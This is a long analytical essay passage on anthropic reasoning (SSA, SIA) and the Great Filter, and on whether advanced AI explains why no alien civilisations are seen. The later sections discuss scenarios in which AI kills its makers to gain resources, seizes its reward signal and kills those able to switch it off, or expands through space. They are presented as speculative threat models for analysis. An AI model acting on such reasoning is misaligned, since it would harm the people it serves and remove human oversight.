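SSA leads to the *Doomsday Argument* if we replace room numbers with birth order. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far. If there will be 200 billion in total, our place is unremarkable, but if there will be 200 trillion, we are among the first 0.05%. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter future by 1,000. SIA cancels this, as it did with the room number, because a longer future also contains more people you might have been, so for a while SIA seemed to be the more optimistic rule.

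### Grace's two kinds of world

In March 2010, Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA again suggests the danger lies ahead once we consider other planets. Imagine two worlds that seem equally likely before we take our own existence into account. Each contains exactly one civilisation that expands, too far away for us to see unless it is our own. In the early-filter world, only one civilisation ever reaches our stage, and it expands. In the late-filter world, 1,000 reach our stage and 999 of them fail.

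The late-filter world has 1,000 times as many people in our situation, so under SIA, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favor. This lowers our estimated chance of expanding from about 50% to about 0.2%.

SSA gives even odds if the reference class contains only observers at our stage, because everyone in the class is in our situation in both worlds. The answer changes if the class also includes later observers. Suppose the 999 failures die out immediately, and the expanding civilisation has *M* later people for each person at our stage. The share of observers who are at our stage is then 1/(1 + *M*) in the early-filter world and 1,000/(1,000 + *M*) in the late-filter world.

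| Later people for each person at our stage (*M*) | Share at our stage, early filter | Share at our stage, late filter | SSA odds for the late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 100% | 100% | Even |
| 9 | 10% | 99% | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 500 to 1 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 |

With enough later people in the reference class, SSA makes our prospects look nearly as bad as SIA does, but for a different reason. Suppose the 999 failures don't die out but stay on their home planets, and each eventually has as many people as the expanding civilisation. SSA then returns to even odds, while SIA still gives 1,000 to 1. So the SSA argument points towards futures with few people, while the SIA argument points towards futures in which civilisations like ours don't expand, whether or not they survive.

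In a thesis the same year, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace applied both rules and a third, full non-indexical conditioning, under which you weigh each world by the chance that somebody in it has exactly your memories. That chance is higher in a world with more people like you, so the results usually resemble those of SIA. At most one of the three rules is correct, but Grace concluded that all of them imply a greater risk of human extinction than people otherwise think. If so, we have reason to be more worried even without knowing which rule is right. However, she noted that SSA gives different results with some parameters. In the top row of the table, for example, it gives no reason for extra worry.

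The reference class can also include creatures at earlier stages than ours. According to Grace's summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, smaller filters between those stages and ours are then more likely under SSA, because they leave a larger share of the class at our stage. If the past filter is smaller, the future filter must be larger to explain why we see no other civilisations.

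The shift under SIA can overwhelm almost any other evidence. In Grace's example, someone sees a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and is otherwise sure that the future part is at most a factor of ten. If the whole filter is a factor of 10^22, having half of it ahead means that 10^11 civilisations reach our stage for each one that expands, compared with at most ten otherwise. This ratio of at least 10^10 outweighs the initial billion-to-one odds, so the person becomes at least 90% confident that half the filter lies ahead.

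### Dying out or staying at home?

Failing to expand doesn't have to mean dying out, since a civilisation can live on happily at home.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out how much of the bad news this removes. They call *q* the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to spread between galaxies. If we start out radically unsure how often civilisations like ours arise, SIA changes the probability of each value of *q* in a simple way:

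new probability of *q* ∝ old probability of *q* / *q*.

If you initially thought *q* was equally likely to be 50% or 1%, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of 1%, and your average estimate falls from about 25% to 2%. A low *q* becomes more likely because it allows civilisations like ours to be common without filling the universe before we could appear.

The forum post *SIA won't doom you* raised an early objection to Grace, pointing out that arguments about the filter depend on time and that we know roughly how old our galaxy is. Olson and Ord's calculation answers this objection, because it takes the present age of the universe as given and still produces the shift.

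Olson and Ord then split *q* into the chance of surviving and the chance that survivors expand. If the two are independent, SIA divides the probability you assign to each possible value of either chance by that value. Suppose you think each chance is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Your estimate of each then falls from 50% to 18%. They conclude that we can't attribute the whole shift to peaceful civilisations that stay at home, because SIA amplifies every independent danger that all civilisations face.

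That is correct, but the amplification can be tiny. If you think the chance of survival is either 90% or 80%, SIA lowers your average only from 85% to 84.7%. You might be much less sure whether survivors expand. If you think that chance could be anything from 100% down to one in a million, nearly all of the shift is in your estimate of expansion. SIA can therefore make someone almost certain that humanity will never settle other galaxies while hardly changing their estimate of the extinction risk. How frightening the argument is depends mostly on how unsure you already were about survival.

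A survey of the sky that finds no expanding civilisations does not change the new estimate of *q*. If humanity began to expand, that would completely reverse the shift in the estimate, but by then the warning would be no use to us.

Part of the argument can be tested in practice, which is unusual for this subject. By the same reasoning, SIA divides the probability of each possible expansion speed by the cube of that speed, since slow expansion also leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord accept that if engineers find much faster travel is practical, this would also discredit their warning about human survival.

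### Why are we so early?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start instead from when we appeared. They use Carter's hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues dispute. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth has 10^6 times the chance of producing advanced life. Small red stars can shine for trillions of years. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all of it should appear in the distant future, which would make us strangely early.

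"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that we appeared early because civilisations like ours face a deadline. The deadline exists if some civilisations are "grabby", which means that they expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control, last until another grabby civilisation displaces them, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, nobody can appear in an empty region and wonder where everyone is, so anyone who does wonder must live before then.

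The model needs three numbers:

- *How often grabby civilisations arise.* Hanson and colleagues estimate this by treating today's date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin. They argue that the date is informative even if our own descendants never become grabby, just as you can estimate how high you could jump on a strange planet without jumping.
- *How fast they expand.* We see none on their way, which suggests that they are fast.
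- *How sharply the chance of advanced life rises with time.* The history of life on Earth suggests a power of 3 to 12, with 6 as a cautious middle value.

With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

The model doesn't give the chance that a civilisation like ours becomes grabby, but it does link that chance to the number of quiet civilisations, which don't expand. Suppose quiet civilisations last a million years on average. We should then expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations turn grabby, and one to be active now only if fewer than about one in 10 million do. Hanson and colleagues say that such low chances would bode badly for our future. A radio signal from a quiet neighbour would therefore be bad news in the same way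 as a fossil on Mars, although quiet civilisations might simply choose not to expand.

### What the 2.5% figure depends on

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and applied SIA and SSA to it separately. He varied eight quantities, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, and the fraction of civilisations that expand. Of the many possible worlds he generated at random, the one that fitted best under SIA had about 7,000 grabby civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe. In that world, only about 2.5% of civilisations like ours ever expand.

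That figure describes a single well-fitting world and isn't an average. It also depends heavily on what Cook assumed about the fraction before using SIA. He gave it a median of about 50% and ruled out anything below 1%, largely to keep the simulation reliable. Dividing each fraction's starting probability by that fraction, as Olson and Ord's rule requires, gives a new median of about 12%. If the minimum were one in a million instead, the new median would be about 0.7%. SIA favors smaller fractions, and it is mainly the minimum Cook chose that keeps the median from being lower.

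His result also depends on assuming that every civilisation has the same chance of expanding, so we can't be unusually careful or reckless, and that the 2.5% world contains no simulated people. A machine that killed its makers and then spread would count as a civilisation that expanded, so the figure is not an estimate of how many civilisations survive.

The two rules disagree about whether we are alone in the observable universe. With Cook's middle set of starting assumptions, the chance that we are is below 0.1% under SIA and about 89% under SSA. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used SSA but reached the opposite conclusion to Cook's SSA result. Cook thinks they went wrong by changing reference class halfway. They compared us with observers on planets like Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, but with observers on all planets to show that we are early. If we use one class throughout,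 a simpler explanation for when we appeared is that planets of long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Cook's own SSA result would reverse if astronomers showed that such planets can.

### Where would most observers like us live?

Kipping uses SIA to ask how full the universe is likely to be. In his model, a galaxy is still empty with probability e^-*X*, where *X* is the expected number of expansions to have reached it. If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the expansions, the number of observers like us is proportional to

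*X* × e^-*X*.

The first factor rises because a universe with more expansions also produces more civilisations, while the second falls because fewer places are left for them to arise.

| *X* | Share of the universe filled | Weight under SIA, compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |

The peak is at *X* = 1, where the filled share is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. SSA gives little guidance here, because our existence is compatible with both a nearly empty universe and a nearly full one, as long as each contains somebody like us.

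We can't infer our own prospects from this weighting alone. With slow machines and Kipping's earlier starting date, *X* = 1 requires about one expansion for every 700,000 galaxies. Civilisations like ours could be that rare and all expand, or every galaxy could produce one and only one in 700,000 expand. The universe would be just as full in both cases, but SIA favours the second by 700,000 to 1 because it has that many more civilisations like ours, as in Grace's argument.

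### Are we in a simulation?

A civilisation that had settled many galaxies could use a small part of its computing power to simulate people in our situation, perhaps to study its own past. Bostrom has argued that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never get that far, the ones that get there run hardly any such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

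In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu sets out an objection based on interviews with Carl Shulman. SIA favours worlds with more observers in our apparent situation, and simulations could supply far more of them than planets could. Suppose the settlers of a galaxy would run a trillion times as many simulated people like us as there would be natural ones in a galaxy full of failed civilisations. SIA then favours the settled galaxy by a trillion to one. A severe late filter counts against a world because it leaves fewer civilisations to run simulations. Xu concludes that someone who follows SIA should believe that we are simulated and have no strong view about late filters in the universe outside the simulation.

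Even if we doubt that simulated people would be conscious, the self-indication assumption (SIA) can still imply that we are probably simulated. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would be conscious, and they would outnumber natural people by a trillion to one, SIA favours simulation by a million to one. We could avoid this conclusion only if we were nearly certain that simulated people could never have experiences.

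The objection doesn't make our future safe, however. If we are not simulated, Grace's argument applies in full. If we are simulated, our early history would take far less computing power to simulate than a galaxy of settlers, so whoever runs the program might well stop it before we left the solar system. Our danger would then come from the program ending, and that would not be evidence about the risk from nuclear war, plagues or AI.

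### Can we trust either rule?

Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher* thought experiment shows why many people reject SIA. Physicists have two theories left, equally well supported, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Grace's argument has the same form, with the late filter as the theory that implies more observers.

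SSA avoids this but needs a reference class, and in the two-world example the choice of class moved the odds from even to 999 to 1. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice does no harm as long as the class is large enough for the question. They propose a rule that multiplies the chance that somebody exactly like you exists by the chance of picking you from everyone in the class. For a woman born in Wales who knows nothing about the sizes of countries, the result is the proportion of people who are Welsh. If she first thought every proportion equally likely, taking her birthplace into account raises the chance that Wales has more people than the United States from 1/2 to 3/4.

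This rule gives the same odds for Grace's two worlds as the table gives for SSA. Since the question is about what happens after our stage, a reference class that excludes later observers seems too small, and with later observers included, the late filter is again more likely if those who fail die out. This somewhat supports Grace's claim that the rules agree. But Brewer and colleagues offer only intuitive arguments about reference classes and leave a formal theory for later. *Antropocentric Bias*, a more hostile critique, calls the whole method incoherent. Kipping, who uses both rules, says that no definitive theory exists.

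Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA either. They prefer something closer to *anthropic decision theory*, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for deciding how to act without first settling these probabilities. Under it, you consider what would happen if everyone in your position made the same choice. If you care mainly about the very long future, the factor of 1,000 disappears and you should give both worlds equal weight. In the late-filter world, 1,000 civilisations make your choice, but it affects the far future in only one of them, as in the early-filter world. If you care mainly about people alive today, the factor remains, because a precaution that saved lives in the late-filter world would save them on up to 1,000 planets.

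## Could AI be the reason we see no other civilisations?

If there is a late filter, nearly every civilisation must encounter it, and advanced AI is an obvious candidate. A species that can build radio telescopes can probably build computers, and it might build a superintelligence a century or two later. The astronomer Michael Garrett and Mark Bailey, who heads a department at the US National Intelligence University, have both argued that AI could be the filter. But both also expect machines to be good at spreading through space, which makes the silence harder to explain.

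### A race between two technologies

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) suggests that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might take many decades or even centuries. AI can improve quickly because it needs mainly data and computing power, whereas settling other planets takes a lot of energy, better materials and a way to stay healthy in space. A species with only one planet might lose everything in an AI disaster that a species with several could survive and learn from.

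He expects other civilisations to develop the two technologies in the same order. Their AI might kill them even before it became superintelligent, if rival states let it control weapons and its fast decisions turned a small conflict into a nuclear war. The war would destroy the machines too. A superintelligence might instead see living things as a nuisance that uses too much energy and space, and release a lethal virus.

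Garrett then estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are detectable by radio at any one time. In the Drake equation, he puts the product of the three astronomical factors at about 0.1 a year and the product of the next three, which cover life, intelligence and technology, at another 0.1. That gives

*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 × *L*.

If civilisations stay detectable for 100 to 200 years, *N* is 1 or 2, and our searches would almost certainly miss them.

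The figure of 100 to 200 years comes from assuming that AI destroys every civilisation before that civilisation settles a second planet. The second 0.1 is also an assumption. Garrett calls it highly optimistic and says biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller.

Radio silence does little to support these inputs. If civilisations stayed detectable for 100,000 years, the Galaxy would have 1,000 of them among its 100 billion stars, and a perfect search of a million stars would have only about a 1% chance of including one. If the second 0.1 were instead one in a million, civilisations could transmit for a million years each and the Galaxy would still contain only 0.1 of them on average. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, also points out that many scenarios besides AI could limit how long a society communicates.

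Garrett's inputs imply that a new civilisation appears in our galaxy about once a century, which makes 50 million in the past five billion years if the rate was constant. We would see no sign of them only if none of them left behind machines that spread.

### Ruling out the other suspects

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, arrives at AI as the filter by elimination. He doubts that the filter is early, because that would make Earth a rare exception, and he thinks we should assume our planet is typical. This argument is weak because, as noted earlier, our existence can't show that planets like ours are common.

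He is more convincing about natural disasters. He cites a 2019 study that put humanity's yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even at the higher rate, a civilisation would have a 93% chance of surviving a thousand years, which might be long enough to reach other stars.

Bailey thinks climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons take rare expertise to build, and the states that have them fear retaliation. But AI is spreading everywhere, though people don't fully understand it. An advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on Earth, and the Neanderthals died out after sharing the planet with us. Bailey also cites the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and concludes that such an AI might well compete with its makers for resources and win.

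This shows that AI is dangerous in a way that could apply to many civilisations. But we can identify the filter by elimination only if it is among the candidates we consider, and nobody knows what technologies we could develop in the next few centuries.

### The AI should be visible

An AI can destroy a civilisation without reducing the signs of intelligence that we could detect from Earth. If it kills its makers and then spreads from star to star, it has passed the Great Filter by Hanson's definition, even though its makers have not.

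The 2012 forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI") makes this objection at length. It quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible", and cites an earlier, more detailed discussion by Katja Grace. One commenter replied that the people most worried about AI had never thought otherwise, and that dangerous AI makes the silence harder to explain.

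The objection applies most strongly to the kind of AI in the direct argument for extinction. That AI kills us because more resources help it reach almost any goal (premise D4). Other stars have resources too, so it should expand beyond its own solar system for the same reason.

A simple formula shows what the AI explanation requires:

expected number of visible expansions = *N* × [*d* × *v* + (1 − *d*) × *s*].

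Here *N* is the number of civilisations that reached our stage within view, long enough ago for us to see the results. *d* is the chance that AI destroys a civilisation, *v* is the chance that a destructive AI then expands visibly, and *s* is the chance that a civilisation that AI doesn't destroy expands visibly. If *v* and *s* are equal, *d* makes no difference. If both are 10%, a million civilisations produce 100,000 visible expansions whether AI destroys all the civilisations or none. AI can help explain the silence only if destructive AIs are much less likely to expand than their makers would have been.

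Suppose a million civilisations reached our stage and AI destroyed half of them. Even if only 2 in a million of the destructive AIs expanded visibly, there would be one visible AI on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 37%. The half-million surviving civilisations would also have to expand just as rarely.

| Civilisations that reached our stage within view | Destructive AIs, if AI destroys half | Largest share that can expand visibly, if we expect at most one |
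|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, unlike the first, almost no other civilisation reached our stage, so the sky would still be empty even if every destructive AI set out to colonise space. The objection therefore shows that AI can explain the silence of many civilisations only if something keeps almost all of the destructive AIs out of sight, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

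### Perhaps the AI dies too

Garrett's nuclear war scenario avoids the objection because it would leave no machines to expand. The collapse of Schwitzgebel's superorganism would also avoid it if the superorganism's machines depended on the same failing system as its people.

A commenter on *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion, but does it really?* suggests another way this could happen. Perhaps most civilisations first build something like our language models, which could learn enough from its makers to destroy them but still make things up in unfamiliar situations. One of those mistakes might later destroy the AI too. The commenter calls this pure speculation, though the AI described resembles the unstable one that Raiden imagined.

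*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that the filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after a civilisation develops self-replicating probes. The probes could carry on whatever happened to the civilisation. The paper adds that such probes need AI to work. AI can therefore explain the absence of other civilisations only if it destroys them when it is able to kill everyone but not yet able to sustain itself in space.

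That gap may exist, and every civilisation might have to cross it, so it is a better candidate explanation than a string of unrelated accidents. But it would have to stop almost every civilisation. If AI-driven wars wiped out 99% of Garrett's 50 million civilisations, the other 500,000 would still have survivors who might rebuild and try again. Some species might also cross the gap in a few years, or settle a second planet before they built dangerous AI.

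This explanation also does not involve a unified superintelligence with lasting control. A machine that is destroyed in a war it entered by mistake never gains that control, so premise D6 fails, even though its makers would die too.

### Perhaps it has no wish to expand

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that human intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over. Natural selection favours life that spreads, but machines might not inherit that drive. The forum post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects that an AI is unlikely to be aggressive enough to kill its creators yet uninterested in expanding.

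That is a fair objection, but an AI could conceivably kill its makers and still not spread through space. An AI that had taken control of its own reward signal might kill the only creatures able to switch it off, and then only want to keep the signal running. But accidents, rival AIs or the death of its star could still end the signal, so if it wanted its reward to last as long as possible, it would have a reason to set up copies elsewhere.

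The astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed a different reason in 2026. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that he expects civilisations to hand more and more complex decisions to AI. If people want to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI might advise against it. This explanation for the silence does not predict extinction.

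Ivliev accepts that an AI might have no use for flags and empires, but he thinks it would still want backups. He gives a simple condition for when they are worth sending:

*p* × *V* > *c*.

*V* is the value a civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, *p* is the chance of a disaster that would end both if everything were in one place, and *c* is the cost of the backups.

Sending backups to other stars could take very little energy. Ivliev imagines a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its energy of motion would be about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which humanity now uses in a little over two seconds. Launching one towards each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years would take less than seven hours' worth of humanity's energy use. Building the probes and slowing them down would take extra energy. But suppose seven hours' worth covered everything, and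 a civilisation valued its survival at only one year's energy. The backups would be worth sending if they worked and the chance of a disaster was above about 0.08%.

Some civilisations might prefer other projects. Ivliev discusses the *transcension hypothesis*, in which they turn inward and pursue ever denser and more efficient computing, and the *aestivation hypothesis*, in which they wait for the universe to cool so that they can compute using less energy. He replies that a civilisation could do either and still send a few probes. One that planned to wait for billions of years would have an especially good reason to protect itself first.

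These explanations all work only if almost every AI makes the same choice. If 1% of the AIs from Garrett's 50 million civilisations wanted to expand, there would be 500,000 expansions. Popov could answer that the choices aren't independent, because rational minds might all reach the same conclusion, as they do in arithmetic. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, rational minds need not share any goals, and what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, has no reason to think expansion is pointless.

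### Perhaps the machines stop when nobody needs them

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) thinks the filter is falling birth rates. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. If it settles at about 1.35, his model projects roughly 10 million people in 2549 and fewer than 10,000 soon after 3000. He suggests that any species with medicine, contraception and a comfortable life would follow the same path.

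Dougan accepts that machines could outlast their makers, so he asks why none are colonising the Galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious but remain tools, which stop working when the last member of the species dies. He takes the lack of any visible machines as evidence for this, because conscious machines would have spread and we would have seen them.

This inference confuses whether a machine feels anything with whether it can keep spreading. Bacteria spread very well, and few people think they are conscious. A probe needs to navigate, find materials and copy itself, and if unconscious software can do those things, the probe will spread without feeling anything. A conscious machine might also choose not to expand. The silence is therefore evidence against expanding machines, whether or not they are conscious, but it is almost no evidence about machines that stay where they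 are.

Dougan could reply that only a conscious machine would have a reason to continue once nobody was left to give it orders. But a machine doesn't need a new reason if its old instructions still apply. A dying civilisation could build probes to preserve its art and genes, and tell them to keep copying themselves. Most civilisations might not do this, but only a few would need to for the explanation to fail.

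Birth rates would also have to fall in every group. Suppose 10 million people on a planet of ten billion had three children per woman, and their descendants did the same. Since about 2.1 children per woman keep a population steady, the group would grow by roughly 43% per generation and reach ten billion in about 20 generations. Dougan says no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate. That is good evidence about the next few decades, but much weaker about small groups over many centuries, let alone other species.

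### Perhaps it expands quietly

Searches for waste heat would easily miss an AI that sent a few small probes to each star and used little energy. Ivliev expects advanced civilisations to expand this way. A civilisation that launched one probe a year would cover the nearest 10,000 systems in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then made two or three more from local materials, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. They might carry scientific archives and frozen embryos, stay dormant most of the time, and avoid planets with life.

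*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations of the Drake equation in which AI usually came to dominate the Milky Way. It argues that such an AI would probably see an unrelated living species as neither a threat nor a resource, and so would ignore or study it. The paper describes this argument as speculative.

Quiet machines could explain why no galaxy glows with waste heat, but they explain the empty Solar System less well, because some should have arrived by now. A small dead probe on the Moon or in the asteroid belt would be easy to overlook, and Ivliev recommends looking for one. He doesn't think hidden probes are the best explanation, though, because every old civilisation would have to stay undetectable to us. He finds it simpler to suppose that no old civilisation within reach of us ever ran a space industry with AI.

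A quiet AI is also less likely to have killed its makers for their resources. If it needs only a few kilograms of metal in each star system, it could easily have left them their planet.

Bailey wonders whether the filter could be alien AI that moves quietly through the cosmos and destroys any living competitors that reveal themselves. But the oxygen in Earth's air has been a visible sign of life for about two billion years, so an AI that wanted to prevent competition, or simply wanted the Earth, would have had plenty of time to act before we invented radio.

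A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagines that the first lasting civilisation in the Galaxy hides an outpost on every planet, lets life evolve undisturbed, and destroys any species that is about to consume the stars. Only one civilisation has to expand successfully, because it then decides the fate of all the others. This is one of the few cases in which a unified agent would help to explain the silence. The idea is almost impossible to test, because the outposts would be undetectable until they acted.

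### Perhaps it moves too fast to see

Another commenter on the same post suggests that AIs might expand at almost the speed of light. The warning time is the difference between how long the light takes to reach us and how long the machines take:

warning time = distance / speed of machines − distance / speed of light.

| Speed of machines | Warning from 100,000 light years away |
|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 900,000 years |
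| 50% | 100,000 years |
| 99% | About 1,000 years |
| 99.9% | About 100 years |

An AI travelling from the far side of the Galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light could reach us only a century after we could first see it leave. The commenter guesses that a civilisation builds a superintelligence less than 200 years after becoming detectable, so two civilisations would rarely see each other in that period.

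The engineering would be difficult. Commenters pointed out that particle accelerators already exceed this speed, but only with tiny particles. Nobody had a good way to stop a machine at the other end, and dust between the stars might destroy it on the way. The idea also works only if nearly all expansions are this fast, because a slower one would be visible for far longer. Even a civilisation that could build very fast probes might choose slower ones because they were safer or needed fewer resources.

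The main problem is that high speed can explain why we don't see an AI approaching, but not why none has already arrived. Garrett's inputs imply a new civilisation every century. If just one in a thousand released a near-light-speed AI, the first would appear after about 100,000 years on average, and its machines would cross the Galaxy in roughly another 100,000. Yet humans appeared billions of years later and have found no sign of such machines.

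### Could we have seen anything else?

One objection to that last point is that if an AI had already consumed the Earth, we wouldn't be here to notice. Anyone who wonders why they see no other civilisations must live somewhere that no such AI has reached, so perhaps we can't infer anything from its absence.

John Leslie imagined a man facing a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The man couldn't have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because that makes his survival much more likely. In the same way, an empty Solar System is likely if expanding AIs are rare and extremely unlikely if they are common.

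The reply does have some force when expansions are only moderately common, because selection can explain why we live in an empty place only if enough empty places are left. If an average of three expansions had reached each galaxy by now, about 5% of galaxies would still be empty, and we would have to live in one of those, which would not be very surprising. But if one in a thousand of Garrett's civilisations had released such an AI, we should expect 50,000 expansions from our galaxy alone. The chance that none happened is e^-50,000, which is practically zero.

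The anthropic rule you follow also affects how strongly our late arrival counts against common expansions. But the selection objection doesn't apply to slow, distant expansions. We could exist while watching one approach, so seeing none is evidence against them.

Some writers suggest that we are alone because we are first. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) proposes that the first civilisation to spread between the stars wipes out all others, perhaps without meaning to, and that we may be that civilisation. Berezin considers this future worse than extinction. The forum post *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* adds that our own future AI might travel faster than light and so reach the past. The universe would then look empty to us because that AI had emptied it. The post notes that such travel may be impossible.

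### What does the silence say about our own AI?

Some people find it reassuring that we see no other civilisations. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that we are probably not unique, so if AIs normally consumed everything within reach, we would see the results. It concludes that we should worry less about that kind of AI and more about some unknown filter. This argument assumes that other civilisations have existed, but we might be alone.

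Suppose AI does the same thing to nearly every civilisation that builds it, and three possibilities seem equally likely: it kills its makers and expands, it kills them and does not expand, or it does no harm and its makers expand. The table shows how the silence should change those probabilities, depending on how common you think civilisations with advanced AI are. "Common" means there have been a great many within view, and "rare" means there have been practically none.

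| What AI does | Before considering the silence | If they are certainly common | If common and rare are equally likely | If they are certainly rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills its makers and expands | 33% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Kills its makers and stops | 33% | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Does no harm, and its makers expand | 33% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| Total chance that AI is deadly | 67% | 100% | 75% | 67% |

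In the last column, the silence has no effect. In the others, it makes AI look more dangerous, but only because we assume civilisations with harmless AI would have expanded, and we don't see any. If they would have stayed at home, the total chance that AI is deadly falls from 67% to 50% when civilisations are common, and to 60% when we are unsure how common they are. The silence can therefore raise or lower our estimate of the danger, and we can't use it to judge our own AI until we decide how common civilisations are and what they do when their AI is safe.

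The silence supports a clearer conclusion if you are confident that AI expands. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that civilisations with advanced AI nearly always expand visibly, whether the AI or its makers do the expanding, and a 10% chance that they never do. Suppose you also think these civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare. After seeing an empty sky, you should be about 91% sure that they are rare, because common civilisations would be silent only if none of them expanded, which you considered unlikely.

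The simplest reason for other civilisations to be rare is an early filter. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an example in which a planet has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of developing superintelligence safely. The sky would be empty and the filter would be almost entirely behind us, but we would still have a 90% chance of disaster. People who expect AI to kill us and then spread can therefore explain the empty sky without a late filter, and an early filter gives them no reason to expect that we will survive.

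Advanced AI could also be rare because something else destroys nearly all civilisations before they build it. Anyone who accepts the anthropic case for a late filter and expects AI to expand through space should take this possibility seriously. A comment on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* concludes that AI deserves less concern relative to disasters that leave nothing behind. That follows only if the AI would expand rather than die with its makers. The conclusion is also only about relative concern, since learning that another danger is larger doesn't make a superintelligence easier to control.

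AI could still be a small part of the filter. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) measures the filter in powers of ten and notes that we can see more than 10^20 stars. If a tenth of the filter is still ahead of us, it reduces our chance of expanding by a factor of at least 10^2, to below 1%. An AI filter of that size would have to stop about 99 in 100 civilisations, which is much easier to believe than 50 million out of 50 million. But it would explain why we see no others only if earlier steps had already reduced the number we could otherwise see to about a hundred.

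New evidence could change these conclusions. Bailey suggests that finding an alien AI with no sign of the species that built it would support the idea that AI is the filter. It would suggest that machines can outlast their makers, but the makers might have died of something other than AI. If we found one such AI, we would also have to explain why we hadn't found many more. A radio signal from living neighbours might be more informative, because it would suggest that civilisations like ours are common. Expansionist AI would then become less likely, and we would have more reason to worry about disasters that leave no machines running.
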